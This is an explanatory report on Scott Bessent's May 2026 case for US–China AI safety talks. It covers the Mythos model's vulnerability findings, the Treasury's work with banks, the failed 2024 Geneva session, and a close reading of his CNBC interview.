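# Scott Bessent's case for US–China AI talks at the May 2026 Beijing summit

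## The officials, the summit and the earlier US–China talks on AI

On 14 May 2026, during President Donald Trump's summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC (2026) that the "two AI superpowers" would start talking about AI. He said they would set up a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors, meaning chiefly criminals, hackers and terrorists, and that the talks were possible because the United States was in the lead. His remarks drew attention because the two governments had held no official talks on AI for exactly two years, and because, as David Lawder of Reuters reported that day, a new model called Mythos from the American company Anthropic had exposed major software flaws that banks were hurrying to repair.

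### The officials

Bessent became Treasury secretary in January 2025. He had been chief investment officer of George Soros's fund and later founded a hedge fund, Key Square. The Treasury collects federal taxes, borrows on the government's behalf, enforces financial sanctions and monitors the stability of the banking system. It does not ordinarily test software, but it has long held talks with Beijing about money and trade. By 2026 Bessent was the administration's main economic negotiator with China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that on the Beijing trip he also represented the United States in the proposed AI talks.

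Bessent's counterpart in the economic talks is Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy and is a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group. He has known Xi since the 1980s, when both worked in the government of the coastal city of Xiamen. He spent decades in China's richer eastern regions, then worked at the national planning agency, and in 2023 took over responsibility for economic talks with the United States from Liu He, who had negotiated with the first Trump administration. Some observers thought he lacked international experience, according to Fortune's *China surrounded Xi’s aide with seasoned experts to seal U.S. deal* (2025), a Bloomberg account of the May 2025 tariff talks in Geneva. He faced Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in those talks, and made up for his inexperience with his staff. At the press conference afterwards,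 he sat between two vice ministers who had long experience of American negotiators.

One of the two was Liao Min, the vice finance minister, who was mentioned in 2026 when the governments began to discuss an AI channel. He has a degree from Cambridge and has held posts at China's central bank, its banking regulator and several commercial banks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Liao Min* page. In May 2018 he was promoted to deputy to Liu He in the office of the party commission that coordinates economic policy. Caixin Global's *Veteran Regulator Made Deputy to Xi’s Adviser Liu He* (2018) reported the promotion while he was in the United States with Liu's trade delegation. He moved to the finance ministry the same year.

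Liao took on a larger role in the negotiations in September 2019, when he led a Chinese team to Washington for the first time to prepare a meeting between Liu and Trump's negotiators. A diplomatic observer quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese vice-minister heads to Washington as trade talks’ focus broadens* took his selection as a sign that the agenda would go well beyond trade. Under the Biden administration, he ran the Chinese side of the Economic Working Group, a regular forum the two governments set up in 2023. He also oversees the office that drafts China's import tariffs and plans its tariff negotiations. He is one of the few senior Chinese economic officials who dealt directly with both Trump administrations and the Biden administration. His expertise is in finance and tariffs, and he has no evident background in computing.

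### Models, chips and export controls

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In May 2026 they included Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Carnegie Endowment researcher Scott Singer (2026) wrote that both models had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. He expected Chinese models to catch up with them soon.

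Who can use such a model, and for what, depends on what its developer does with the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls. Customers send requests to those computers over the internet, so the company can record or refuse any request, close a customer's account, or alter the model for everyone at once. Anthropic restricted Mythos further, announcing on 7 April 2026 that it would not offer the model to the public. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first.

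The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. (Officials and journalists usually call such models "open-source", which strictly means something broader.) The developer cannot see what users do with their copies and cannot take them back. Users can also retrain the model, which makes it hard to preserve the developer's safeguards, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) explain in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They add that almost all of China's models are open-weight. The leading American models are mostly closed. When an American official speaks of keeping powerful models from criminals, the practical problem therefore differs between the two countries, because an American company can guard its weights but a Chinese company has often already published them.

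Training and running frontier models also takes very large numbers of specialised chips, the best of which come from the American company Nvidia. US export controls limit the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. The Commerce Department writes the rules and grants the licences. The controls are meant to slow China's progress in AI, and Beijing has objected to them at almost every meeting on the subject.

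In May 2026 the test case was Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful chip by Lawder's description. The Trump administration had approved limited exports of it to China in January while continuing to restrict newer designs such as the B30A, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Under the conditions of the approval, according to Fudan University's account, the US government was to receive a share of the sales revenue, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing before they went to China. Around the time of the summit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. By 25 May Nvidia had not delivered any.

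Trump said as he left Beijing that China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan researchers replied that this confused effect with cause, because the American conditions had raised fears of tampering and hidden access. Both explanations are probably partly right. The researchers also reported that Chinese-made chips made up more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025, and argued that Beijing was unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on supplies that Washington could interrupt.

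Bessent told CNBC that he had no knowledge of the H200 approvals and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. This was a fair description of how the US government divides the work, but it meant that Bessent, who led the American side on AI, did not control the one thing Chinese negotiators had asked for when the two governments last met.

### The talks of 2023 and 2024

That earlier effort began under Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden. In November 2023 Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that experts from the two governments should meet to address the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

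Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Chhabra was responsible for technology at the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, the Chinese foreign ministry's director-general for North American and Oceanian affairs, chaired for the Chinese side.

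Each government then published its own summary of the meeting. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive", stressed that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but did not say what kind of misuse. In the Chinese summary, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, Beijing asked for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Both governments agreed that AI brought opportunities as well as risks. They announced no joint project and no date for another session.

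Six months later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This remains the most concrete joint statement the two countries have made about AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, writing on the day of Bessent's interview, called it a clear red line and a foundation to build on (Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*), though he also thought that problems of verification and trust would make it hard to go further on nuclear matters soon. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government had already decided on the policy for its own reasons, that neither made its restraint conditional on the other's, and that they negotiated only when and where to announce it. Their reading fits the facts better, because the statement was not a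 formal agreement and gave neither side a way to check on the other.

No second session followed, and none was put on the agenda after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump and Xi named AI as a field for cooperation when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), but official talks on AI risk did not resume.

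### Why the Geneva session achieved little

Rush Doshi, a China specialist who worked on Biden's National Security Council, told the Wall Street Journal that the talks achieved little because Beijing sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, which relays his explanation, says he led the negotiations, but Chhabra and Center headed the US delegation at the Geneva session.

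Other American analysts give similar accounts. Singer writes that Washington brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, but they met Chinese foreign-policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander call the session a mismatch and say it drifted into politics and trade.

Doshi's version is too simple if taken literally. Both governments' lists of participants show that China also sent its science and technology ministry, its industry and information technology ministry, its internet regulator and its national planning agency. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Judging by institutions alone, the Chinese delegation was more technical. However, the lists do not name most of the individuals, and a science ministry can send a diplomat, so they do not show which participants understood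 how to test a model.

A former practitioner of international law, writing in Geopolitechs soon after the session, noted that the arms control department of China's foreign ministry normally handles negotiations on global AI governance. Beijing gave the chair to the North America department instead. The writer inferred that China saw the meeting mainly as a way to manage its relations with Washington, much as it had treated earlier talks on climate change, and saw AI safety as secondary.

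Chinese accounts of the same talks identified different obstacles. Two weeks after Geneva, the Tsinghua researchers Sun and Zhang (2024), in *Keeping the genie bottled*, listed the difficulties facing cooperation. They began with American export controls, which they did not expect Washington to loosen in the short term, followed by the technology alliance it was building against China and the speed of AI development, which left regulators everywhere behind. They did not mention the composition of the delegations. Scholars quoted in the party-run newspaper Global Times (*China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, 2024) argued more bluntly that the United States treated AI as a field of strategic competition, and that this undermined cooperation.

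The underlying disagreement is about what AI talks are for. The Geopolitechs writer had attended several unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts and found that they had different concerns. The Americans wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, such as AI being used to make biological or nuclear weapons, and whether it would hold its companies to the same standards as American ones. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop AI and the reach of American sanctions. Some also thought China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to meet legal requirements on watermarking, training data and safety evaluation, while American companies mostly made voluntary promises. People who hold these views see export controls as central to any discussion of AI between the two governments. Singer considers export controls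 a separate matter and argues that Washington should reject any trade of chips for safety commitments.

In both explanations, the Chinese side raised export controls and the Americans had not come to negotiate about them. A delegation of Chinese engineers would presumably have made the same complaint, since it was their government's position. American officials had also told reporters beforehand that they did not expect Geneva to produce any concrete agreement. Who attended probably mattered more to the quality of the conversation than to the result.

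Beijing's stated preference has since moved closer to what Doshi had wanted, or perhaps was never far from it. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China was seeking technical engagement on AI, not political talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University maintains that Beijing has consistently asked for this, which is hard to reconcile with the choice of chairman in 2024. Xiao also concedes that Beijing has not set out a public agenda of its own.

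A week before the Beijing summit, China had not yet named anyone to lead its side of the new talks, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). Liao Min of the finance ministry was taking part in the preparations for China, opposite US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

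## How AI reached the summit agenda and why the Treasury led

Bessent's involvement in AI grew out of the Treasury's responsibility for the banking system. Banks had warned of threats to the American payment rails, the systems they use to send money to one another. They feared an outage that would stop them from making payments, and advanced AI models had increased that fear. These warnings helped bring Bessent into AI policy, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). The release of Mythos in April 2026 made the matter urgent.

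### What Mythos could do

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to steal data, crash a machine or take it over. Finding these mistakes and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them, used to require scarce expertise. In its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that AI models could now do both better than all but the most skilled humans.

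Working mostly without human guidance, Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. Developers have since fixed the flaws in all three examples.

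Mythos was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking skill to its general ability to write and reason about code. Other companies' models would therefore probably gain the same skill as they improved at programming, and Anthropic expected this to happen soon.

That expectation is why Anthropic wanted defenders to start first. Searching software for flaws lets criminals attack it as well as letting companies repair it, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous requests. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorgan Chase. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

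Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as exceptionally powerful, but outside testers mostly agreed. In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated multi-stage cyberattacks used by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using a previous Anthropic model. Reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, also checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical in open-source programs. About 91 percent were real, though only 62 percent were as serious as the model estimated.

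### The banks and the Treasury

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury. They had called the meeting at short notice, and many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry gathering. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, whose bank already had access to Mythos, could not attend.

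Regulators class all of these banks as systemically important, so trouble at any one of them could spread through the financial system. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence signalled concern about that risk, separate from the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic.

None of the examples Anthropic had published came from a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser flaw that would have let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The officials' concern was still reasonable, because banks use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. Central banks elsewhere reacted similarly. The Bank of Canada met the country's major lenders that Friday, and the Bank of England was preparing a meeting of its own.

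Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement, by contrast, presents the limited release as the company's own decision and ties any wider release to better safeguards, though it mentions continuing discussions with American officials. According to Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*, Bessent later called the April meeting "less dramatic" than it had seemed and said it was meant to make sure that large institutions were prepared.

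The Treasury then worked with the 11 largest banks to make sure they patched their vulnerabilities. Bessent planned to do the same with the "super-regional" banks, the next tier down, and then small community banks (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said he was confident of a "smooth transition" to the new capabilities.

Anthropic's figures for open-source software give some reason to doubt that it would be smooth. By 22 May the company had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the programs' maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A large bank has paid staff and can move faster than volunteers, but it also depends on software that other people maintain. A community bank has far fewer engineers to install the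 patches.

### Bessent and Anthropic

Meanwhile, the administration was in court with Anthropic, the company whose model it wanted to use. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally used for foreign adversaries, after the company refused to let the military use its software for all lawful purposes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but a court had put that order on hold.

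Mythos made the ban awkward because the Treasury wanted to use the model to look for vulnerabilities, as Semafor reported in April. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by mid-April the White House was discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos across the government, and that even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security. On 14 April, Bessent publicly praised the model as a "step function change in abilities", according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*.

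Three days later Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei, and both sides called the meeting productive. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) quotes a source familiar with Bessent's thinking, who said that he understood Anthropic was a private company but saw "a role for government to play here". The two sides set the Pentagon dispute aside and discussed how other departments might use Mythos. One government official complained that Anthropic was using a "cyber weapon" to find friends in the administration, and was succeeding.

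Wiles, who did not usually deal with AI policy, helped Bessent reopen communication with the company because she took his concerns about the financial sector seriously, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The Pentagon's designation stayed in place, but by late April Bessent had working relations with the banks and with the developer of the model that worried them.

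### The Chinese request and the report of 6 May

In April, a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic officials at a closed meeting in Singapore and pressed for access to Mythos. Anthropic refused. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, hosted the meeting as a "Track 2" dialogue, meaning unofficial talks that can prepare the way for official ones. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays the story from the New York Times, which reported in May that the exchange had alarmed National Security Council officials.

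American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. This was an inference, and it may be right because Chinese think tanks often work closely with the government, but the reports offer no direct evidence for it. The request was also made openly to company staff at a conference, which is very different from trying to steal the model. Any Chinese institution worried about the security of the country's banks would have had an obvious reason to ask.

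On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI and might add the subject to the Beijing summit's agenda. Both governments had recognised that powerful models could cause crises that neither was ready to manage, according to the Journal's summary in OODA Loop's *U.S. and China Pursue Guardrails to Stop AI Rivalry*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Bessent confirmed the report's main point in an interview on 14 May.

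The Journal's sources described regular meetings on three risks, which The Decoder lists as unexpected behaviour by AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. The governments were also discussing an AI hotline. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) said it was unclear how often the meetings would take place.

Only the item on non-state actors resembled the problem Bessent had been working on since April, and the match was imperfect because Mythos was a closed model that criminals could not download. The fear was that they would soon be able to download an equally capable model.

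Bessent was leading the American side of these preparations. Liao Min had taken part for China so far, probably because of his role in the economic negotiations, but Beijing had not named anyone to lead its side.

China's approach to AI risks had also changed since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. American officials could now hope for talks in which both sides accepted that the extreme risks were real.

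### Why the Treasury led

Bessent already ran the most active channel between the two governments. He had led the American side in economic talks throughout the run-up to the summit (Associated Press, *Bessent leads U.S. talks with China ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, Fortune, 2026). His team met the Chinese in Paris in March and by video in April (Patrick and Magnier, *China, US confirm Seoul trade talks days before Trump-Xi summit in Beijing*, 2026). Adding AI to these talks was quicker than building a new channel in the few weeks before Trump's visit.

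Other departments had stronger formal claims to lead. The State Department had co-led the Geneva delegation in 2024. The Commerce Department writes the export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main technical office for testing models. But Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been out of favour for part of the year, partly because colleagues thought he lacked a firm grasp of his department's responsibilities.

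The two main architects of Trump's AI policy were leaving the White House. David Sacks left for an advisory council in the first half of 2026, and Sriram Krishnan was due to leave by the end of June. Axios's list that month of the officials running AI policy included nobody from the State Department or the White House science office.

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, might have led the response to Mythos, but Bessent thought he was moving too slowly to protect the financial system and other critical infrastructure. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute between the two men over their responsibilities. Politico (2026) reports that Dimon, the head of the largest American bank, had also told Bessent he was worried about the speed of the government's response. Politico's sources in government and industry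 doubted that Cairncross had the necessary expertise. These sources were anonymous, and some may have had an interest in the outcome.

The main arguments for Bessent were his access and the trust he had earned. He was one of the few officials who could speak to He Lifeng, the banks and Amodei. A source told Axios that companies and critical infrastructure operators regarded him as "a sober actor". Putting an economic official in charge also made it less likely that Beijing would again give the lead to its foreign ministry, which Rush Doshi had blamed for the poor results of 2024.

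Beijing would not necessarily send engineers. The Treasury does not oversee AI model testing, and a finance ministry is no better placed than a foreign ministry to discuss why a model behaves unexpectedly or how an autonomous weapon might fail. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts. Bessent could have done this by borrowing staff from Commerce, but that depended on cooperation between departments, and Cairncross believed the Treasury was already too involved. A White House spokesperson said Bessent and Cairncross were working closely together.

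The limits of Bessent's authority became clear in June. Amazon took its concerns about safety at Anthropic to him, but Lutnick signed the letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take Mythos offline.

Critics of the economic channel also had reason to worry about chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks Beijing sees Washington's wish for AI talks as a chance to win concessions, according to Domino Theory. An official negotiating over tariffs, aircraft and soybeans is used to trading one thing for another, and might be tempted to treat AI safety the same way. But Bessent could not grant chip licences himself, so any trade involving them would have needed the agreement of Commerce or the president.

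On balance, the Treasury was a sensible choice for starting talks quickly, but it was much less suited to conducting them unless other departments supplied the technical knowledge.

### The meeting in South Korea

Bessent met He Lifeng for about three hours on 13 May, the day before the summit, in a reception hall at Incheon airport near Seoul. Kim and Goh (2026) report in *US Treasury’s Bessent, China’s He wrap up S. Korea talks* that Liao Min accompanied He, as did Li Chenggang, the vice commerce minister and China's lead trade negotiator.

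The two sides wanted to preserve a truce from October 2025. Under it, Washington had suspended its highest tariffs and Beijing had eased its restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in products from electric cars to weapons. American officials hoped to sell aircraft, farm goods and energy, while Beijing again wanted looser American export controls. Kim Tae-hwang, a professor of international trade at Myongji University in Seoul, expected little movement before the leaders met and thought the United States was unlikely to relax its technology controls.

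China's state news agency, Xinhua, described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on economic and trade issues and on practical cooperation. The account in RTHK's *China, US hold 'candid' economic and trade talks* (2026) does not mention AI. Bessent and He may still have discussed it, since Liao was there and the Journal had reported on the preparations a week earlier. Bessent joined Trump in Beijing later that day.

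## What Bessent told CNBC on 14 May 2026

Joe Kernen, an anchor of CNBC's morning programme *Squawk Box*, interviewed Bessent from New Jersey at about 2:15 a.m., according to StationLM, a website that transcribed that day's CNBC podcast. It was early afternoon in Beijing, and Trump and Xi had already met. The wording below comes from the unofficial transcript that CNBC (2026) published. The conversation was mostly about trade, Iran and inflation. Apart from a brief exchange about Nvidia chips, AI came up only near the end. Just after Kernen asked about AI, CNBC cut away to show Trump's toast at the state banquet, so viewers heard Bessent's answer late.

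Bessent brought up the talks with Beijing without being asked about China. Kernen had mentioned a newspaper story about Anthropic overtaking OpenAI, Anthropic's blacklisting and the danger of hackers using Mythos, and asked how the country should navigate all this. Bessent was more cautious about Taiwan, declining to "get out ahead of the president". The White House had not announced any AI talks, so he apparently thought he could speak first on AI.

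### The talks and the protocol

Bessent began by calling the United States the "undisputed leader" in AI, then said, "We're actually going to be discussing the AI guardrails with the Chinese." He explained that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had "a very advanced AI industry". The second point matters as much as the first, because Washington would have little reason to consult a country whose industry was too weak to produce dangerous models. The phrase "two AI superpowers" likewise places China above every country except the United States, without making the two equal.

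Bessent said the superpowers were "going to start talking", so by his account the dialogue had not yet begun. The talks would "set up a protocol" on "how do we go forward with best practices". A protocol can be a formal diplomatic agreement, often one that supplements a treaty, but Bessent's loose phrasing better fits the everyday office meaning of an agreed procedure. Best practices are usually methods that professionals recommend to one another, with no legal force. On the plainest reading, the two governments would agree on a way to develop and share sound methods for handling AI. That would be much less than a treaty, though nothing he said ruled one out.

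He gave the protocol one purpose, "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Lawder reported that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system, though "non-state actors", taken literally, would also cover universities and the AI companies themselves.

Lawder's report described the aim as keeping these groups from "exploiting" the most powerful models, which is slightly different from preventing them from obtaining the models. A criminal can exploit a closed model through an ordinary customer account without having a copy, so the developer has to screen customers and requests as well as guard the weights. Bessent probably had both aims in mind, but the two governments would need to agree on different practices for each.

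Bessent named only the threat from outsiders, not what the two governments themselves might do with AI. The outsider threat is the easiest for them to discuss because neither has to accuse the other or restrain its own armed forces and spies. The Wall Street Journal had reported a week earlier that the talks might also cover autonomous weapons and unexpected behaviour by AI models.

A protocol limited to non-state actors would leave out a large threat, however. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that American intelligence agencies consider China itself the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States. It also notes that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a largely autonomous AI spying campaign by hackers affiliated with China, who targeted 30 organisations and broke into several. If those hackers worked for the Chinese state,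 such a protocol would not apply to them. Asked after the summit whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, Trump said he had, and added, "what they do, we do too."

### Reports of a signed pact

Bessent used the future tense for both the talks and the protocol. Later in the interview he spoke in the present tense of discussions that "we are able to have", but he may have meant the preparations that he and Chinese officials had already begun. Some headlines wrongly announced that the two countries had unveiled a protocol or signed a pact.

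The mistake is understandable because "protocol" sounds like the name of a document, and leaders sign documents at summits. "Set up" is also the same in the present and past tense, so if an editor shortens "will set up a protocol" to fit a headline, it can read as though the work is finished.

More careful reports avoided the error. The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026) described the two countries as discussing guardrails, and Semafor wrote that the United States planned to begin talks. Lawder kept the future tense for the protocol, but he wrote that the delegations were already discussing guardrails at the summit. Bessent had said only that they were going to discuss them.

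Trump was vaguer than Bessent when he left Beijing the next day. He told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together" on guardrails. Asked which ones, he replied, "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". The two governments had no standard set of guardrails. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that the summit had produced no schedule, working group or signed text on AI, though officials speaking on background suggested that the governments were considering a regular dialogue.

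China announced such a dialogue the following week but gave no date, and Washington had issued no matching statement when CSIS published its analysis. As late as 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the governments were only agreeing to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). They were still arranging the talks meant to produce the protocol four months after the supposed signing.

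### The American lead

Kernen next asked whether the government would settle its dispute with Anthropic. Bessent said he would not speak for the Defense Department and would "isolate" its quarrel with the company. He said Anthropic had been "very engaged" with the White House and the Treasury. After describing the Treasury's work with the banks, he returned to China and made the claim that CNBC used for its headline.

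It was "of the utmost importance", he said, that the United States keep its lead. Washington could have "fulsome discussions" with the Chinese "because we are in the lead", and he did not think "we would be having the same discussions" if China "were this far ahead of us". (Strictly, "fulsome" means excessive or insincere, but many Americans use it to mean "thorough", as Bessent evidently did. Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026), a blog post of the same day, has "wholesome discussions" instead.)

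Bessent did not explain how a lead makes talks possible, and his words allow two explanations. One is that Beijing wants to talk because a country that is behind may learn from the leader about dangers it has not yet met and gain some influence over the rules. Lawder understood Bessent this way and reported him as saying that the American lead was why Beijing was interested in guardrails. The other is that Washington is willing to talk because a country that is ahead can discuss safety without much fear that accepting limits will make it lose the race, while a country that is behind may feel it cannot accept them.

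As Chinese models catch up, Chinese interest in the talks should fade if Bessent meant Beijing's motives, and American interest should fade if he meant Washington's. He may have believed both explanations, since "we are able to have" fits either.

His claim was also narrower than some of the reporting suggested. According to Lawder, Bessent did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading, but Bessent said only that they would not be "the same". That leaves room for talks on other terms, perhaps with Beijing setting the agenda. He was imagining a China "this far ahead", meaning a Chinese lead as large as the American one, and did not say what would happen if the two countries were level. That case was more pressing in May 2026 because the American lead, which Bessent did not quantify, amounted to months rather than years, as CSIS noted.

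### Innovation and the three laboratories

When Bessent said that "what we don't want to do is stifle innovation", he was explaining how the government dealt with American companies. He had just called Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "very good partners", and he repeated the point about innovation a few minutes later, adding, "We're just consulting with them." Lawder's report puts the remark directly after its account of the talks with China, so a reader could easily take it as a condition that Washington was placing on the protocol. Bessent would presumably have applied the same principle to an agreement with Beijing, since any practices in it would bind or guide the same companies, but he did not say so.

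Bessent said the government's task was to find "the highest performance calculus", giving "the most innovation and the highest level of safety". Some measures help with both. A company that finds and repairs flaws in its software before criminals do has a safer product and loses little by it. But many safety measures hold back innovation. Longer testing delays a release, and a rule against publishing weights prevents outside developers from building on them. In these cases the government has to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other. Bessent did not say how he would make that choice, but he said that he was "very satisfied" with progress and that everything the companies had done so far was voluntary.

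Bessent expected the pressure on this arrangement to grow. He called Mythos a "step function jump", meaning a sudden gain in ability, and predicted another from OpenAI's next release and a third from Google's Gemini "in a few months". A gain of this kind had alarmed the banks in April.

In his second answer, Bessent turned to how models would affect businesses and said that events would be "much more on a ramp than a step function" from then on. The models could still improve in jumps while banks and other companies felt the effects gradually, provided that developers gave early warning and companies patched their systems in time. Banks were already compiling data that the Treasury would pass on to small and community banks. Gradual effects depended on the voluntary consultations working each time with all three laboratories. They also depended on no developer outside the arrangement releasing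 an equally capable model without warning, and the arrangement included no Chinese developers.

### Joint standards or American ones

Bessent's last sentence on AI is hard to reconcile with the rest of his remarks. Immediately after saying that the lead made the talks possible, he said the United States would "put in U.S., the best practices, U.S. values on this" and spread them worldwide. Lawder tidied the first part to "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and took "this" to mean the AI models themselves.

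A few minutes earlier, Bessent had said that the "two AI superpowers" would work out best practices together. Now he described the practices as American, based on American values, and said Washington would roll them out to the world, which presumably includes China. A Chinese negotiator could not easily sign a document that Washington had described this way, even if every practice in it were sensible.

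Bessent may have been talking about two separate projects, a narrow security agreement with Beijing and a broader set of American standards that would spread through American companies' products and allied governments. That division could work. Engineers in both countries could accept a rule that developers must protect their models' weights from theft, because it involves no particular political values. Rules about what a model may tell its users would be harder to agree on, because the two governments disagree about what people should be allowed to read and write.

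He may instead have meant that Washington would decide on its rules first and then use the talks to persuade China to accept them. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, had proposed something close to this. According to Domino Theory, he told Politico earlier in May that a larger American lead would let the United States develop the regulations it thought best and then push China to adopt them. On this view, the lead would help Washington shape the outcome as well as give it the confidence to talk, and "a protocol" with China would largely mean Chinese consent to American rules.

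The second interpretation fits the transcript somewhat better, because Bessent began the sentence with "so", directly after his claim about the lead. But he was speaking unscripted to an American business audience, at the end of a long answer. The sentence is better evidence of how he wanted the talks to sound at home than of a worked-out negotiating position. Chinese officials could also read the interview, so what he said still mattered.

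### What he left open

In the same interview, Bessent gave far more detail about another new body, a "board of trade", than he did about AI. Each government would choose about $30 billion of goods for lower tariffs, from areas that were not strategically important. He gave fireworks as an example of something the United States would never make again.

Bessent did not say which models the protocol would cover. He used the phrase "these models" after listing American ones, all from companies that already kept their weights private, and he never mentioned the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. An agreement limited to models like Mythos would require little of China until its companies built something equally capable, while one that included open-weight models would immediately affect much of the Chinese industry.

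Bessent also did not name any specific practices. He could have meant testing before release, tighter security at laboratories, checks on customers or warnings between governments, and these would require very different negotiations. He did not say who would enforce them. The American government was relying on voluntary cooperation, so it had no obvious way to guarantee that its own companies would comply. Beijing already imposed legal requirements on its developers, though for its own purposes. Neither government had offered the other a way to verify compliance. Bessent gave no date for the first meeting and did not say who would attend.

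Bessent's largest omission was export controls. He called the American lead vital but, as Domino Theory observed, did not say what part the controls played in preserving it. Nor did he say whether Washington would discuss them if Beijing asked. Kernen had given him a chance to address the controls earlier in the interview by raising a Reuters report, published just before they spoke, on the Chinese companies cleared to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. "This is news to me," Bessent replied. He said he knew there had been "a lot of back and forth" on the H200, but that it was "a Commerce Department function".

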